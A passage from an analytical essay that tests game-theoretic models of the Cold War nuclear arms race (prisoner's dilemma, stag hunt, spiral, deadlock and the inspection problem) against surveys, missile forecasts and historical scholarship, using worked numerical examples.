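If the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, a government could try to correct its rival's mistake by cooperating first. In a second article with the main title *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) compared two strategies in a laboratory experiment. Status Quo matched the other player's moves, while Disarmament Initiatives began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. Some subjects faced these strategies in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma.

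The Status Quo condition kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. The Disarmament Initiatives condition produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the payoffs would suggest, because in any single round only a player with stag-hunt preferences gains by answering restraint with restraint. Matching alone is a poor way out of an established race because it answers arming with more arming.

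Plous chose the payoffs in the experiment, so the subjects' behaviour cannot show which payoffs the superpowers had. The experiment does show that the choice of model matters in practice, since the same opening concessions worked better in one game than in the other.

In the 1993 article, Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. The time limit caps the loss if the rival does not respond. Suppose that, in each round, mutual restraint is worth 4 to Washington, arming alone 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 1. Washington restrains itself for three rounds while Moscow keeps arming, and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that Moscow will then join in for the next twenty. Compared with a mutual race, Washington loses 1 in each of the three rounds, for a total of 3. Without discounting, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20 × 2 = 8, so the attempt is worthwhile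 even though Washington thinks it will probably fail. If restraint alone were worth −5, the loss over three rounds would be 21 and the attempt would not be worthwhile. An initiative therefore makes most sense with weapons a country can do without for a while. Gorbachev's concessions later in the 1980s came closest to testing the idea.

### Can the surveys bear the weight?

Senators had good reason to tell a researcher that mutual disarmament was the best outcome, whatever they privately wanted, because few elected politicians would say they hoped the other side would disarm while theirs built more weapons. The public declarations that Plous reviewed have the same weakness. They are especially hard to trust because both governments publicly proposed disarmament measures that they knew the other would refuse, then accused it of intransigence.

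This bias is worse than ordinary noise because it can produce the same pattern that Plous found. Two governments might each want a lead over the other above all, yet tell an interviewer that they would prefer mutual disarmament because it sounds better. Each would also say, truthfully, that its rival wants a lead. Their answers would describe a perceptual dilemma even though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from stated preferences unless respondents have a reason to be frank.

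The evidence on the Soviet side is weaker still. The Politburo, the small group that led the Communist Party and made the main decisions, did not open its deliberations to Western researchers, so the 1985 study had to use stand-ins. A stand-in could repeat the official Soviet position, which favoured disarmament, or guess what the leaders wanted, but neither would show how the Politburo ranked a lead in missiles against a treaty. The perceptual dilemma requires both sides to have stag-hunt preferences, so it fails if the study was wrong about Soviet preferences alone.

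For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. A clear merit of asking outsiders is that an Australian has less reason than an American senator to flatter the United States. Plous took the results as further support for the perceptual dilemma. But in another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups, respondents more often saw the superpowers' relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma, though the groups differed. Many thought both nations were aggressive and nuclear war was not unlikely.

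These Australians may have made the same mistake about the superpowers that the superpowers made about each other. But if outsiders are that easily misled about what Soviet and American leaders want, their estimates are also poor evidence when they favour the perceptual dilemma. It seems best to give both sets of outside opinion little weight.

### Was disarmament the choice that leaders faced?

Even if the answers were frank, the question may have been the wrong one. Plous's models compare arming with disarming, but in most years leaders faced narrower choices, such as whether to put several warheads on a missile (MIRVs) or accept a ceiling on launchers. A government's ranking of the outcomes can change with the weapon. It might prefer a world without nuclear weapons to a one-sided lead, and still prefer a lead in MIRVs to a ban on them. The reverse is also possible. NATO relied on nuclear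 weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe, so a Western leader could welcome a ceiling but fear abolition.

Mutual disarmament in a questionnaire also assumes that both sides comply, whereas under a treaty one side might cheat. A senator might value mutual disarmament at 4, a mutual race at 2 and lone disarmament at −5, and see a 30 per cent chance that Moscow would cheat. The treaty is then worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−5) = 1.3 to this senator, which is less than the race. The senator could sincerely call mutual disarmament the best outcome and still vote against the treaty. Votes against arms control are therefore compatible with stag-hunt preferences, but survey support for disarmament is also weak evidence of what respondents would sign.

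Governments' aims in negotiations are a better guide, though these are also open to dispute. On one long-standing view, agreements that preserved mutual vulnerability gave both sides less reason to strike first in a crisis or to compete in building weapons. Two governments playing a stag hunt would want such agreements. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that recent scholars of the SALT negotiations have challenged this view and argued that Washington was far more competitive. If they are right, American leaders still valued an advantage in the 1970s, even though each country could already destroy the other.

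That would not refute Plous, who accepted in a 1993 article that Soviet and American preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma throughout much of the Cold War, and offered the perceptual dilemma as the more accurate model of only the later race. The broader claim that mutual vulnerability had made the race a stag hunt from the 1960s onwards therefore gets little support from the surveys most often cited for it.

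If doubt drove the arms build-up, the build-up should have slowed as doubt eased. American opinion of the Soviet Union is a rough measure of that doubt. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls, found that favourable feeling rose from the intense dislike of the 1950s until 1973, when a majority of Americans were fairly neutral and nearly a fifth liked the Soviets. It then fell sharply, to a low point just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The treaties fit this pattern quite well, since SALT I came near the peak and SALT II went unratified near the bottom, although opinion may have been responding to the diplomacy. But the United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970 and continued through the friendliest years of the decade, which fits the pattern less well.

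## Was it a spiral driven by the security dilemma?

On the spiral reading, both superpowers mainly wanted security but grew more afraid of each other as each kept arming.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) traces the idea of the security dilemma to John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951. Butterfield argued that no leader can know what is in another leader's mind. A government may be certain that its own weapons are for defence, but its rival sees only the weapons. In the 1970s Robert Jervis named the spiral model and asked why the danger is strong in some periods and weak in others.

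### One turn of the spiral

Suppose Washington deploys a new missile out of fear, and Moscow, which cannot tell fear from ambition, deploys one in response. Washington knows that its own missile was defensive and assumes that Moscow knows this too, so it can think of no innocent reason for the Soviet missile. It takes the missile as proof of aggressive aims and builds again.

Jervis found this last step in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, a Soviet protest was evidence of Soviet guilt. By 1978 Jervis thought most American decision-makers accepted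 that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack. According to a figure he cited, 36 per cent of military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive.

Jervis also held that the exchange leaves the first state less safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser finds a gap in this argument. The Soviet reply makes Washington less safe than it was just after deploying its missile, but perhaps no less safe than it was before. If each side adds a hundred similar missiles, the military balance may be back where it was. Washington is then worse off only if something else has changed, and Glaser focuses on Moscow's view of Washington's motives. If Moscow now thinks Washington is greedy, it is more dangerous to Washington, even with the same balance of forces.

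### How a spiral differs from a stag hunt

A stag hunt describes how governments rank the possible outcomes, while a spiral describes how their beliefs about each other change over time. Two governments in a stag hunt can arm for decades without becoming any more afraid. If they could agree to stop on the same day, neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

A spiral also requires each government to be unsure whether its rival is aggressive and to treat the rival's arming as evidence that it is. Each round of building then makes each side think the other is less likely to show restraint, until that perceived likelihood drops below the trust threshold. An agreed date for stopping may no longer be enough, because each side suspects that the other would use the pause to get ahead.

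Jervis lists the security dilemma among the difficulties of international politics that the stag hunt leaves out. A state that arms becomes more dangerous to other states, whereas a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit only deprives the other hunters of their dinner.

(Usage varies. Some economists apply "spiral model" to a stag hunt played once by governments that each fear the other may be a bad type. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term for conflicts that feed on misperception.)

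### Opposite advice

According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, the spiral model and the deterrence model both explain war as the result of a government's false belief that its policy will make the other side comply. That policy is threats in the spiral model and concessions in the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive.

A government that does not know which rival it faces has to weigh the two errors. Here is an example with invented values:

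| Policy | Rival is insecure | Rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 10 | −30 |
| Build-up | −10 | 10 |

If m is the chance that the rival is aggressive, a concession is worth 10 − 40m and a build-up is worth −10 + 20m. The concession is better only if m is below one third, so this government must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival is merely insecure before it makes one. The threshold is this high because the government thinks appeasing an aggressor would be a worse mistake than building up against an insecure rival.

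British policy in the 1930s shows why a government might set the values this way. British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis judged that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, and that it helped destroy Europe.

*Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) applies the same distinction to China and Russia today. Glaser prefers "greedy" to "aggressive" or "expansionist" because a state may also expand to feel safe. A state can be greedy, insecure, both or neither. The hardest case is a rival that is both, because a build-up restrains its greed but also makes it more insecure.

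A cautious government would therefore like to protect itself without frightening anyone. According to Jervis, whether it can do so depends on the weapons.

### Offence, defence and four worlds

Jervis's analysis has two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether weapons that protect a state look different from weapons that let it attack.

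The advantage affects an arms race by changing how much it costs to offset the other side's spending. Suppose Washington spends an extra $100 million on its forces, and either side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. Moscow restores its safety with $50 million, Washington answers with $25 million, and the replies soon shrink to almost nothing. In all, Washington spends about $133 million and Moscow about $67 million. If it instead costs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the replies grow without limit, from $120 million to $144 million to $173 million and so on. The advantage also matters in a crisis, because a state that would do better by striking than by waiting has a reason to strike first.

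If weapons for attack and defence can be told apart, a state that wants only security can show that it is not an aggressor by buying only defensive ones. Its rivals also get a warning if it starts buying offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, doubted that anyone could draw the line, since a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that many cases are unclear but thinks that some are clear, such as a fixed fortress, which cannot be used to invade another country.

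Neither superpower could protect its cities from nuclear attack, but each could destroy the other's after absorbing one. Jervis argues that this has the same effect as an advantage for the defence, and estimates that the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Nuclear weapons also reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A weapon that can only retaliate against cities is defensive, because using it first would be suicidal, while a weapon that would let a state escape retaliation is offensive.

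- **Hardened silos** are defensive, since they protect missiles without helping anyone to strike first. The missiles inside them are harder to classify, because they can either retaliate against cities or attack the other side's silos.
- **Submarine-launched missiles** were the most clearly defensive of the main weapons in 1978. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the weapon for hunting other submarines. One side could therefore build more of them without giving the other a military reason to respond.
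- **MIRVs** favour the attacker, because one missile can threaten several silos.
- **Missile defence** is offensive if it covers cities. Around missile fields it protects the ability to retaliate, and some supporters of arms control accepted it there.

Jervis combines the two variables into four worlds, each with a nuclear version:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
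| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons, or on MIRVed ICBMs | A milder security dilemma: both rely on well-protected ICBMs without MIRVs |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: both rely on submarines that the other can find | Doubly stable: both rely on submarines that the other cannot find |

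The superpowers were never in just one of these worlds, because both had missiles in silos and on submarines. MIRVs moved the land-based forces towards the most dangerous world, while the submarines stayed close to the safest.

The safe world also depends on what leaders believe. If they think a larger stockpile shows greater resolve, or that they could fight a nuclear war with a few selected strikes, then extra submarine missiles are also useful for coercion, and attack becomes harder to distinguish from defence. Jervis answered that American statements could shape these beliefs. If Washington kept insisting that weapons beyond those needed for a secure second strike were a waste of money, he argued, a rival would gain little by having more.

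Mearsheimer (2019) rejects the scheme altogether. He does not consider the balance of offence and defence a useful concept, and he denies that states can signal their intentions to each other in meaningful ways. Acharya and Ramsay accept the concept but show that a little doubt about the balance can lead both sides to arm. In their model, two governments face a prisoner's dilemma if offence has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence has it, and each receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of which is true. A government whose estimate points clearly to offence will arm. A government whose estimate points only just to defence knows that its rival's may point to offence, so it arms too. A government with a slightly better estimate then has the same reason to fear that its rival will arm, and so on. If arming is the safer choice for a government in doubt, the only equilibrium is that both arm,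 even when both are certain that they are in a stag hunt.

### When arming is weak evidence

Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) builds on the 1997 model of the spiral. Each state is either a security seeker or an expansionist, and trust is the probability a state assigns to its rival being one that prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it.

How much a new missile should change Washington's mind depends on how likely a Soviet security seeker would have been to build it. Let m be the chance, before the news, that Moscow is expansionist, and q the chance that a security-seeking Moscow would build. If an expansionist Moscow is certain to build, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

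**m ÷ [m + (1 − m)q].**

The example in the opening section had m at 30 per cent and q at 50. Other values of q give very different results:

| Chance that a security seeker would build (q) | Washington's new estimate that Moscow is expansionist |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

The top row is close to Acheson's position. If only an aggressor has anything to fear, a Soviet government that wanted only security would hardly ever build missiles, so building even one is nearly conclusive evidence of aggression. In the bottom row, every kind of Soviet government would build, so building is no evidence either way. Arming is therefore weak evidence of aggression when a state that wants only security has obvious grounds for fear, or when it can protect itself only with weapons an aggressor would also choose.

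Glaser draws two conclusions from the same logic. First, a government that cannot judge a rival's motives by its forces has no reason to assume the worst, because evidence that fits aggressive and defensive motives equally well should not change its estimate of the rival's motives. Second, two security seekers can get into a spiral only if each thinks the other may already feel safe, because otherwise neither would find the other's arming suspicious.

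Restraint can be much more informative than arming. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Moscow is expansionist. An expansionist Moscow would arm 99 per cent of the time, and a Moscow that only feared for its security would arm 90 per cent of the time. If Moscow does not arm, Washington's estimate that it is expansionist falls to about 4 per cent.

Kydd calls a spiral tragic if both states are security seekers, and concludes that such spirals are probably a small share of conflicts. To see why, suppose 30 per cent of states are expansionist, every pair that includes one ends up in conflict, and pairs of security seekers do so 10 per cent of the time. Of 100 pairs, 51 include an expansionist and so end up in conflict. About 5 of the other 49 do too, so about 5 of the 56 conflicts, or 9 per cent, are tragic. If better information cuts the rate of conflict between security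 seekers to 2 per cent, the tragic share also falls to about 2 per cent.

### Mistrust and misperception

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, dispute this conclusion for long-lasting rivalries. They separate three kinds of ignorance. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or is capable of, as when Washington wonders whether Moscow wants to dominate Europe. Misperception is a faulty view of what the other side has done, as when Washington's analysts mistake a weather rocket for a missile test. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side saw earlier or how far it now trusts you, as when Moscow does not know that the analysts made that mistake.

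In their model, one side moves and the other sees a report of the move, which sometimes shows restraint as hostility. The formula in the last section still applies, but q is now the chance of a false report. Suppose Moscow puts the chance that Washington is a bad type at 10 per cent, and restraint is reported as hostility 5 per cent of the time. After one hostile report, Moscow's estimate rises to 69 per cent. With a trust threshold of one half, Moscow switches from restraint to arming, although neither side's payoffs have changed.

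More accurate reports make false alarms rarer but more convincing. If the reports misread restraint 1 per cent of the time, a false alarm raises Moscow's estimate to 92 per cent. If they misread it 20 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 36 per cent, and Moscow holds back because it knows how often the reports are wrong.

The outcome depends on whether Washington knows about the error. If both sides can see the report, Washington can keep showing restraint until Moscow is convinced, and two well-meaning states eventually settle into peace. If only Moscow sees it, Washington faces hostility and cannot tell whether Moscow is reacting to a mistake or was hostile all along. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this can produce permanent conflict or, if memories are short, repeated conflicts separated by long periods of peace. Tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of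 each misreading approaches zero, so they do not accept Kydd's small share for repeated dealings.

Their governments care only about the present round, so they never take a risk now to learn something useful for later. Real governments sometimes do. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, assumes that states care about the future and finds that this can work against the spiral, because a state may hold back for fear of starting a race with a peaceful rival. In this model, a larger share of states that would never arm makes cooperation less likely, because aggressive states then have less reason to expect a response.

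### How well the Cold War fits

Kydd concludes that the early Cold War was not a tragic spiral. He argues that the United States was a security seeker and trusted the Soviet Union at first, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and probably expansionist, so American mistrust was largely justified. The historical evidence supports this conclusion more than his model does, because the model can fit almost any course of events given suitable beliefs and preferences. In the model, stronger states are also more likely to be expansionist, yet the United States was the stronger state in 1945. Kydd's conclusion is mainly about how the Cold War began, so the missile race that followed could still have been a spiral.

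In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) reached a similar view of the conflict as a whole, tracing it to a clash between social systems. The historian Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being stunned that Jervis, of all people, denied that the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. But Jervis thought the arms competition may well have been a security dilemma, at least after the Soviet Union gained a secure second strike in the mid-1960s. From then on, leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority.

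Jervis's clearest example starts with conventional forces. The Soviet Union kept a large army in Eastern Europe, partly to control its allies, and arranged it for attack. Jervis sees no sign that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion of the West after 1950, but Western leaders had to plan for one. The United States therefore developed larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive Soviet posture could have reassured the West much earlier.

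A spiral that began in the mid-1960s is hard to explain, however. By Jervis's 1978 argument, secure second-strike forces should have let both sides relax, but the race went on. Jervis later argued that the theory never convinced the leaders. They believed that deterrence depended on showing resolve, and many kept seeking superiority as insurance in case of war. Jervis calls the result a deep security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for security but cannot both have it, however well they understand each other's motives. If each needs to be ahead to feel safe, reassurance will not end the race. In Jervis's account, mutual security became possible only when both leaderships were willing to give up the hope of superiority in exchange for arrangements that denied it to the other side.

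## Did either side want to stop, and how can the readings be told apart?

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the spiral all assume that both governments preferred mutual restraint to an arms race. If the race was a deadlock, at least one government did not have that preference.

A government might prefer a race because it expects to win, because it hopes to exhaust a poorer rival, or because its generals and arms manufacturers want the orders. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that opponents with hostile designs will ever limit the weapons they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this account, only America's rivals have deadlock preferences. Historians of American policy have recently challenged this account.

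### Which races can end

Downs and colleagues examine three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining (in which each side responds to the other's moves without a written agreement) and negotiation. They work out each state's preferences separately and then combine them, so their analysis can cover cases where the two governments want different things.

If each side knows what the other wants, a lasting race requires both to prefer mutual arming to holding back while the other arms (P > S). All the games in this dispute meet that condition, but they differ in which strategies can work. Unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and negotiation all fail against a rival with deadlock preferences. Tacit bargaining or negotiation can work against a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences, and even unilateral restraint may be enough against one with stag-hunt preferences.

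Downs and colleagues then add uncertainty, and find that some games they had first ruled out as sources of arms races can produce them too. A government may lie about what it wants, have poor intelligence, misread what it sees, or fail to control its own forces. Their examples come from races that did not end in war, which may make all three strategies look more effective than they are.

Even a purely defensive step can have unclear effects on the size of the enemy's arsenal. Suppose one side builds defences that make each enemy weapon about 10 per cent less effective. The enemy now needs roughly 10 per cent more weapons for any given task, but this also makes each task about 10 per cent more expensive, so it may attempt fewer of them. If it cuts its tasks by 5 per cent, it ends up with about 4 per cent more weapons, but if it cuts them by 15 per cent, it has about 6 per cent fewer. Nobody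 can tell which will happen without knowing how badly the enemy wants to be able to carry out those tasks.

### Wohlstetter's forecasts and Warnke's treadmill

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many American critics of the arms race described it as something close to a spiral. They argued that planners in Washington, unsure how many missiles Moscow would build, assumed the worst and built to match it, which forced Moscow to do the same. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested whether the planners had assumed the worst. He compared 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet forces, taken from the Defense Secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union actually deployed.

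| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Each forecast gave a range, and the actual number fell below the top of that range only nine times in 51. These totals understate the error because they include many weapons that already existed or were under construction when officials made the forecasts. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint forecast, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

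Wohlstetter blamed American officials' belief that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and their assumption that Soviet planners agreed. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. In the year to October 1967, the number of operational Soviet launchers rose from 340 to 720. American spending on strategic forces had been falling since the early 1960s.

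He also doubted that an inflated forecast would lead to a build-up. McNamara's main argument against a large missile defence was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it, so a bigger expected threat made the defence look less worthwhile.

The figures refute the claim that Washington always overestimated, but they cover only one decade, which began just after the "missile gap", when American officials had expected many more Soviet ICBMs than appeared. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes inflated forecasts throughout the 1950s and attributes them to analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The same habit seems to have produced both overestimates and underestimates. The 51 forecasts are also not independent, since many concern the same Soviet build-up and one wrong assumption could have spoiled most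 of them. Wohlstetter claimed only that officials sometimes guess too high, sometimes guess too low, and sometimes get it right.

His evidence seriously weakens the idea that exaggerated missile counts drove a spiral. It does not rule out a spiral driven by beliefs about motives, and low forecasts may even have made one worse. Suppose Washington thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Moscow was expansionist. Suppose it was also certain that an expansionist Moscow would build far more than a few hundred missiles, but saw only a 10 per cent chance that a Moscow that wanted only security would do so. When the missiles appeared, Washington's estimate of the chance that Moscow was expansionist would have risen to 81 per cent. The same build-up would have caused much less alarm if officials had expected it.

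Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), by his grandson and namesake, he attacked the premise that a lead was worth having but did not dispute the figures. He compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other. When Moscow moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, Washington built its own and put multiple warheads on its missiles, and Moscow then began to take similar steps. Warnke proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and go further if Moscow froze its build-up. He also opposed building weapons as bargaining chips, warning in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014) that they would bring "only a comparable response from the other side".

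Both men could be right on their facts, since the superpowers could copy each other's technology while their numbers moved in different directions. The Soviet surge during an American pause counts against a simple rule of matching. But it is poor evidence that Moscow preferred racing to restraint, because a country that is far behind may expect an early freeze to make its inferiority permanent. Wohlstetter himself did not draw that conclusion about Moscow. A letter published by the Arms Control Association quotes him as favouring a reduction by both countries "to equal lower totals".

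The dispute has continued. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) presented its own study as an update of Wohlstetter's work, aimed at critics who still say that American weapons are unnecessary and cause other countries to build up their own.

### Did Washington want an advantage?

Once each side can retaliate after any attack, further weapons should be useless and arms control easy. Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders did not act as though they believed this. Between 1969 and 1979 the United States invested heavily in counterforce weapons, which are meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and planned for a long nuclear war. Green thinks a decade of SALT talks achieved little more than very high ceilings on weapons, except possibly for the ABM Treaty.

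Green's explanation is that the nuclear balance was delicate. A modest technical advance could make a government unsure whether enough of its forces would survive an attack, even if it never lost the ability to retaliate. A former senior American intelligence official told Green that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal, an example Marc Trachtenberg picks out in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*. Soviet doubts about whether enough forces would survive could deter Moscow from starting crises, reassure America's allies and make the Soviet Union spend money on protecting its forces.

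Green also explains why Washington negotiated at all. American leaders thought the United States was good at advanced technology but badly placed for a contest in numbers of weapons, which Congress might not fund. They therefore sought limits on numbers and left quality mostly unrestricted.

Wanting an advantage shows only that T was high, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. For deadlock, Washington must also have preferred a race in which both sides improved their missiles to a ban on improving them. Some evidence suggests it did. Fiona Cunningham, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, cites a remark by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger to his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they were hard to verify. A government that wanted to limit cruise missiles would have seen that as a drawback. Green's evidence is probably best read as showing that Washington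 had deadlock preferences about some kinds of qualitative improvement but preferred mutual restraint in numbers.

The reviewers raised several objections:

- Charles Glaser thought the American deterrent was never as delicate as Green claims. An attack on the bombers would have given warning to the missile fields, and the reverse. He accepted that Soviet leaders may have had reason to worry about the future of theirs.
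- Cunningham found little sign that American leaders had worked out how a better arsenal would help in a crisis if Moscow could still destroy American cities. Green replied that the peacetime benefits did not depend on this, only on Moscow reacting to its own doubts.
- Scott Sagan, in a second set of reviews introduced by Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, thought Green underrated the military. A 1974 directive told planners to be able to spare major Soviet cities in a limited war. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the planners had defined "city" in such a way that a strike would have destroyed them all anyway.
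- Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accused Green of attacking a straw man.

Sagan's example is a problem for every game in this dispute, because each treats a government as a single player. It weakens Green's main claim less, since civilians chose to buy the weapons even if they did not control the targeting. Green's case has a bigger gap on the Soviet side, because he worked mainly from American records. In replying to the reviewers, he said only that he suspected Washington was keener than Moscow to escape mutual vulnerability.

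### When both sides want a deal and still fail

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that belief in superiority is enough to prevent agreement. Even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer a treaty that preserves its lead at lower cost. This is a good argument against deadlock where a race only wastes both sides' money. It is weaker if one side wants the race in order to drain the other's economy, because a treaty would take that benefit away. A rival may also refuse to sign a treaty that makes it permanently inferior.

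Their own explanation is that inspectors who can prove a country is not building a banned missile may also learn where its other missiles are, how well they work and how to destroy them. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

In their basic model one state might arm and the other watches it, though an appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results hold when both can arm. In each round, a secret programme costs the cheater K and has a chance a of producing a new weapon, which would improve the cheater's position by G. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability c. The deal saves the two states V between them, all of which can go to reward compliance. With d again the weight on the next round, the deal can deter cheating if

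**d[a + (1 − a)c]V ≥ daG − K.**

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If d is 0.9, a is 0.1, V is 1, G is 6 and K is 0.1, cheating is worth 0.44, and the deal works if the chance of detection is at least 43 per cent. If the programme succeeds 15 per cent of the time instead, the required chance of detection rises to 75 per cent.

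Now suppose that satellites alone would detect a programme 30 per cent of the time, and that inspections could raise this to 60 per cent before they exposed the inspected country to attack. Inspections would then allow a limit on a weapon that requires a 43 per cent chance of detection, but not on one that requires 75 per cent, even though both governments would gain from a limit that worked.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed no other secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, a cheater would get no further ahead than in an open race, because its rival would respond just as quickly. On this view, greed and mistrust are not enough to prevent arms control. That is too strong if a government values the race itself, but it attributes much of the failure to reach deals to the difficulty of safe inspection rather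 than to the payoffs.

The historical evidence is strongest where officials wrote down their fears. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces, and the Admiralty worried that they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A CIA report of 1951 described the same problem in the nuclear race, in which freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would put more American secrets at risk. Later, in Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after suspending his weapons programmes, because the places they wanted to search also held secrets about his personal security. The US government took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

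A government that wants no deal can exploit this difficulty. War on the Rocks gives the example of Open Skies, Eisenhower's proposal that each superpower let the other photograph it from the air. Washington would gain a great deal of intelligence if Moscow accepted, at a time when Soviet safety depended on hiding Soviet weakness, and a propaganda victory if Moscow refused. The offer and the refusal alone cannot show whether either government wanted restraint.

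### What would tell the readings apart

All four readings can end in mutual arming, so the fact that both sides armed doesn't show which reading is right. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under some readings than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reading starts with a 25 per cent chance of being right, and that a one-sided concession has a 10 per cent chance of drawing a lasting response in a prisoner's dilemma, 60 per cent in a stag hunt, 70 per cent in a spiral and 5 per cent in deadlock. If such a response came, the chances of each reading being right would move to about 7, 41, 48 and 3 per cent. The response would count heavily against the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, but would hardly help to distinguish the stag hunt from the spiral.

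The table lists what we would expect to see under each reading. It includes the inspection problem, which can arise in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a spiral.

| Reading | What gets limited | What must change before a deal | What happens to unilateral gestures | How a treaty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Weapons for which cheating is easy to catch or gains little | Faster detection, surer penalties or a smaller gain from cheating | The rival exploits them, unless they are conditional and the game is repeated | One side cheats or breaks out when it expects to gain before the other can respond |
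| **Stag hunt** | Even important weapons, once each side expects the other to comply | Each side's confidence that the other will comply | The rival matches them if it notices them and expects them to last | One side leaves because it expects the other to, though both would rather stay |
| **Spiral** | The weapons that cause most fear, especially those suited to a first strike | Beliefs about the rival's motives | The rival dismisses cheap ones; costly ones reduce its fear and may draw a response | Each side takes unclear acts as bad faith, and fear grows before the treaty fails |
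| **Deadlock** | Weapons that neither side much wants | Preferences, through new leaders, new costs or new technology | The rival keeps arming | One side leaves when the treaty blocks a weapon it wants, even if the other has complied |
| **Inspection problem** | Weapons that satellites can count, or that inspectors can check without learning other secrets | Better satellites or less intrusive inspections | Little, unless they make safe inspection easier | Weapons become too hard to monitor, or inspections reveal too much |

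Several of these expectations overlap. For example, a treaty that covers only what satellites can see fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the inspection problem. Private records can help tell the two apart by showing whether officials worried more about the rival's cheating or about its inspectors. If inspection becomes easy and safe and the two sides still cannot agree, deadlock becomes a more likely explanation.

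A treaty that requires a government to give up a weapon it was eager to build is strong evidence against deadlock, at least for that weapon. A ban on a weapon that nobody wanted is weak evidence, because governments would sign it in any of these games.

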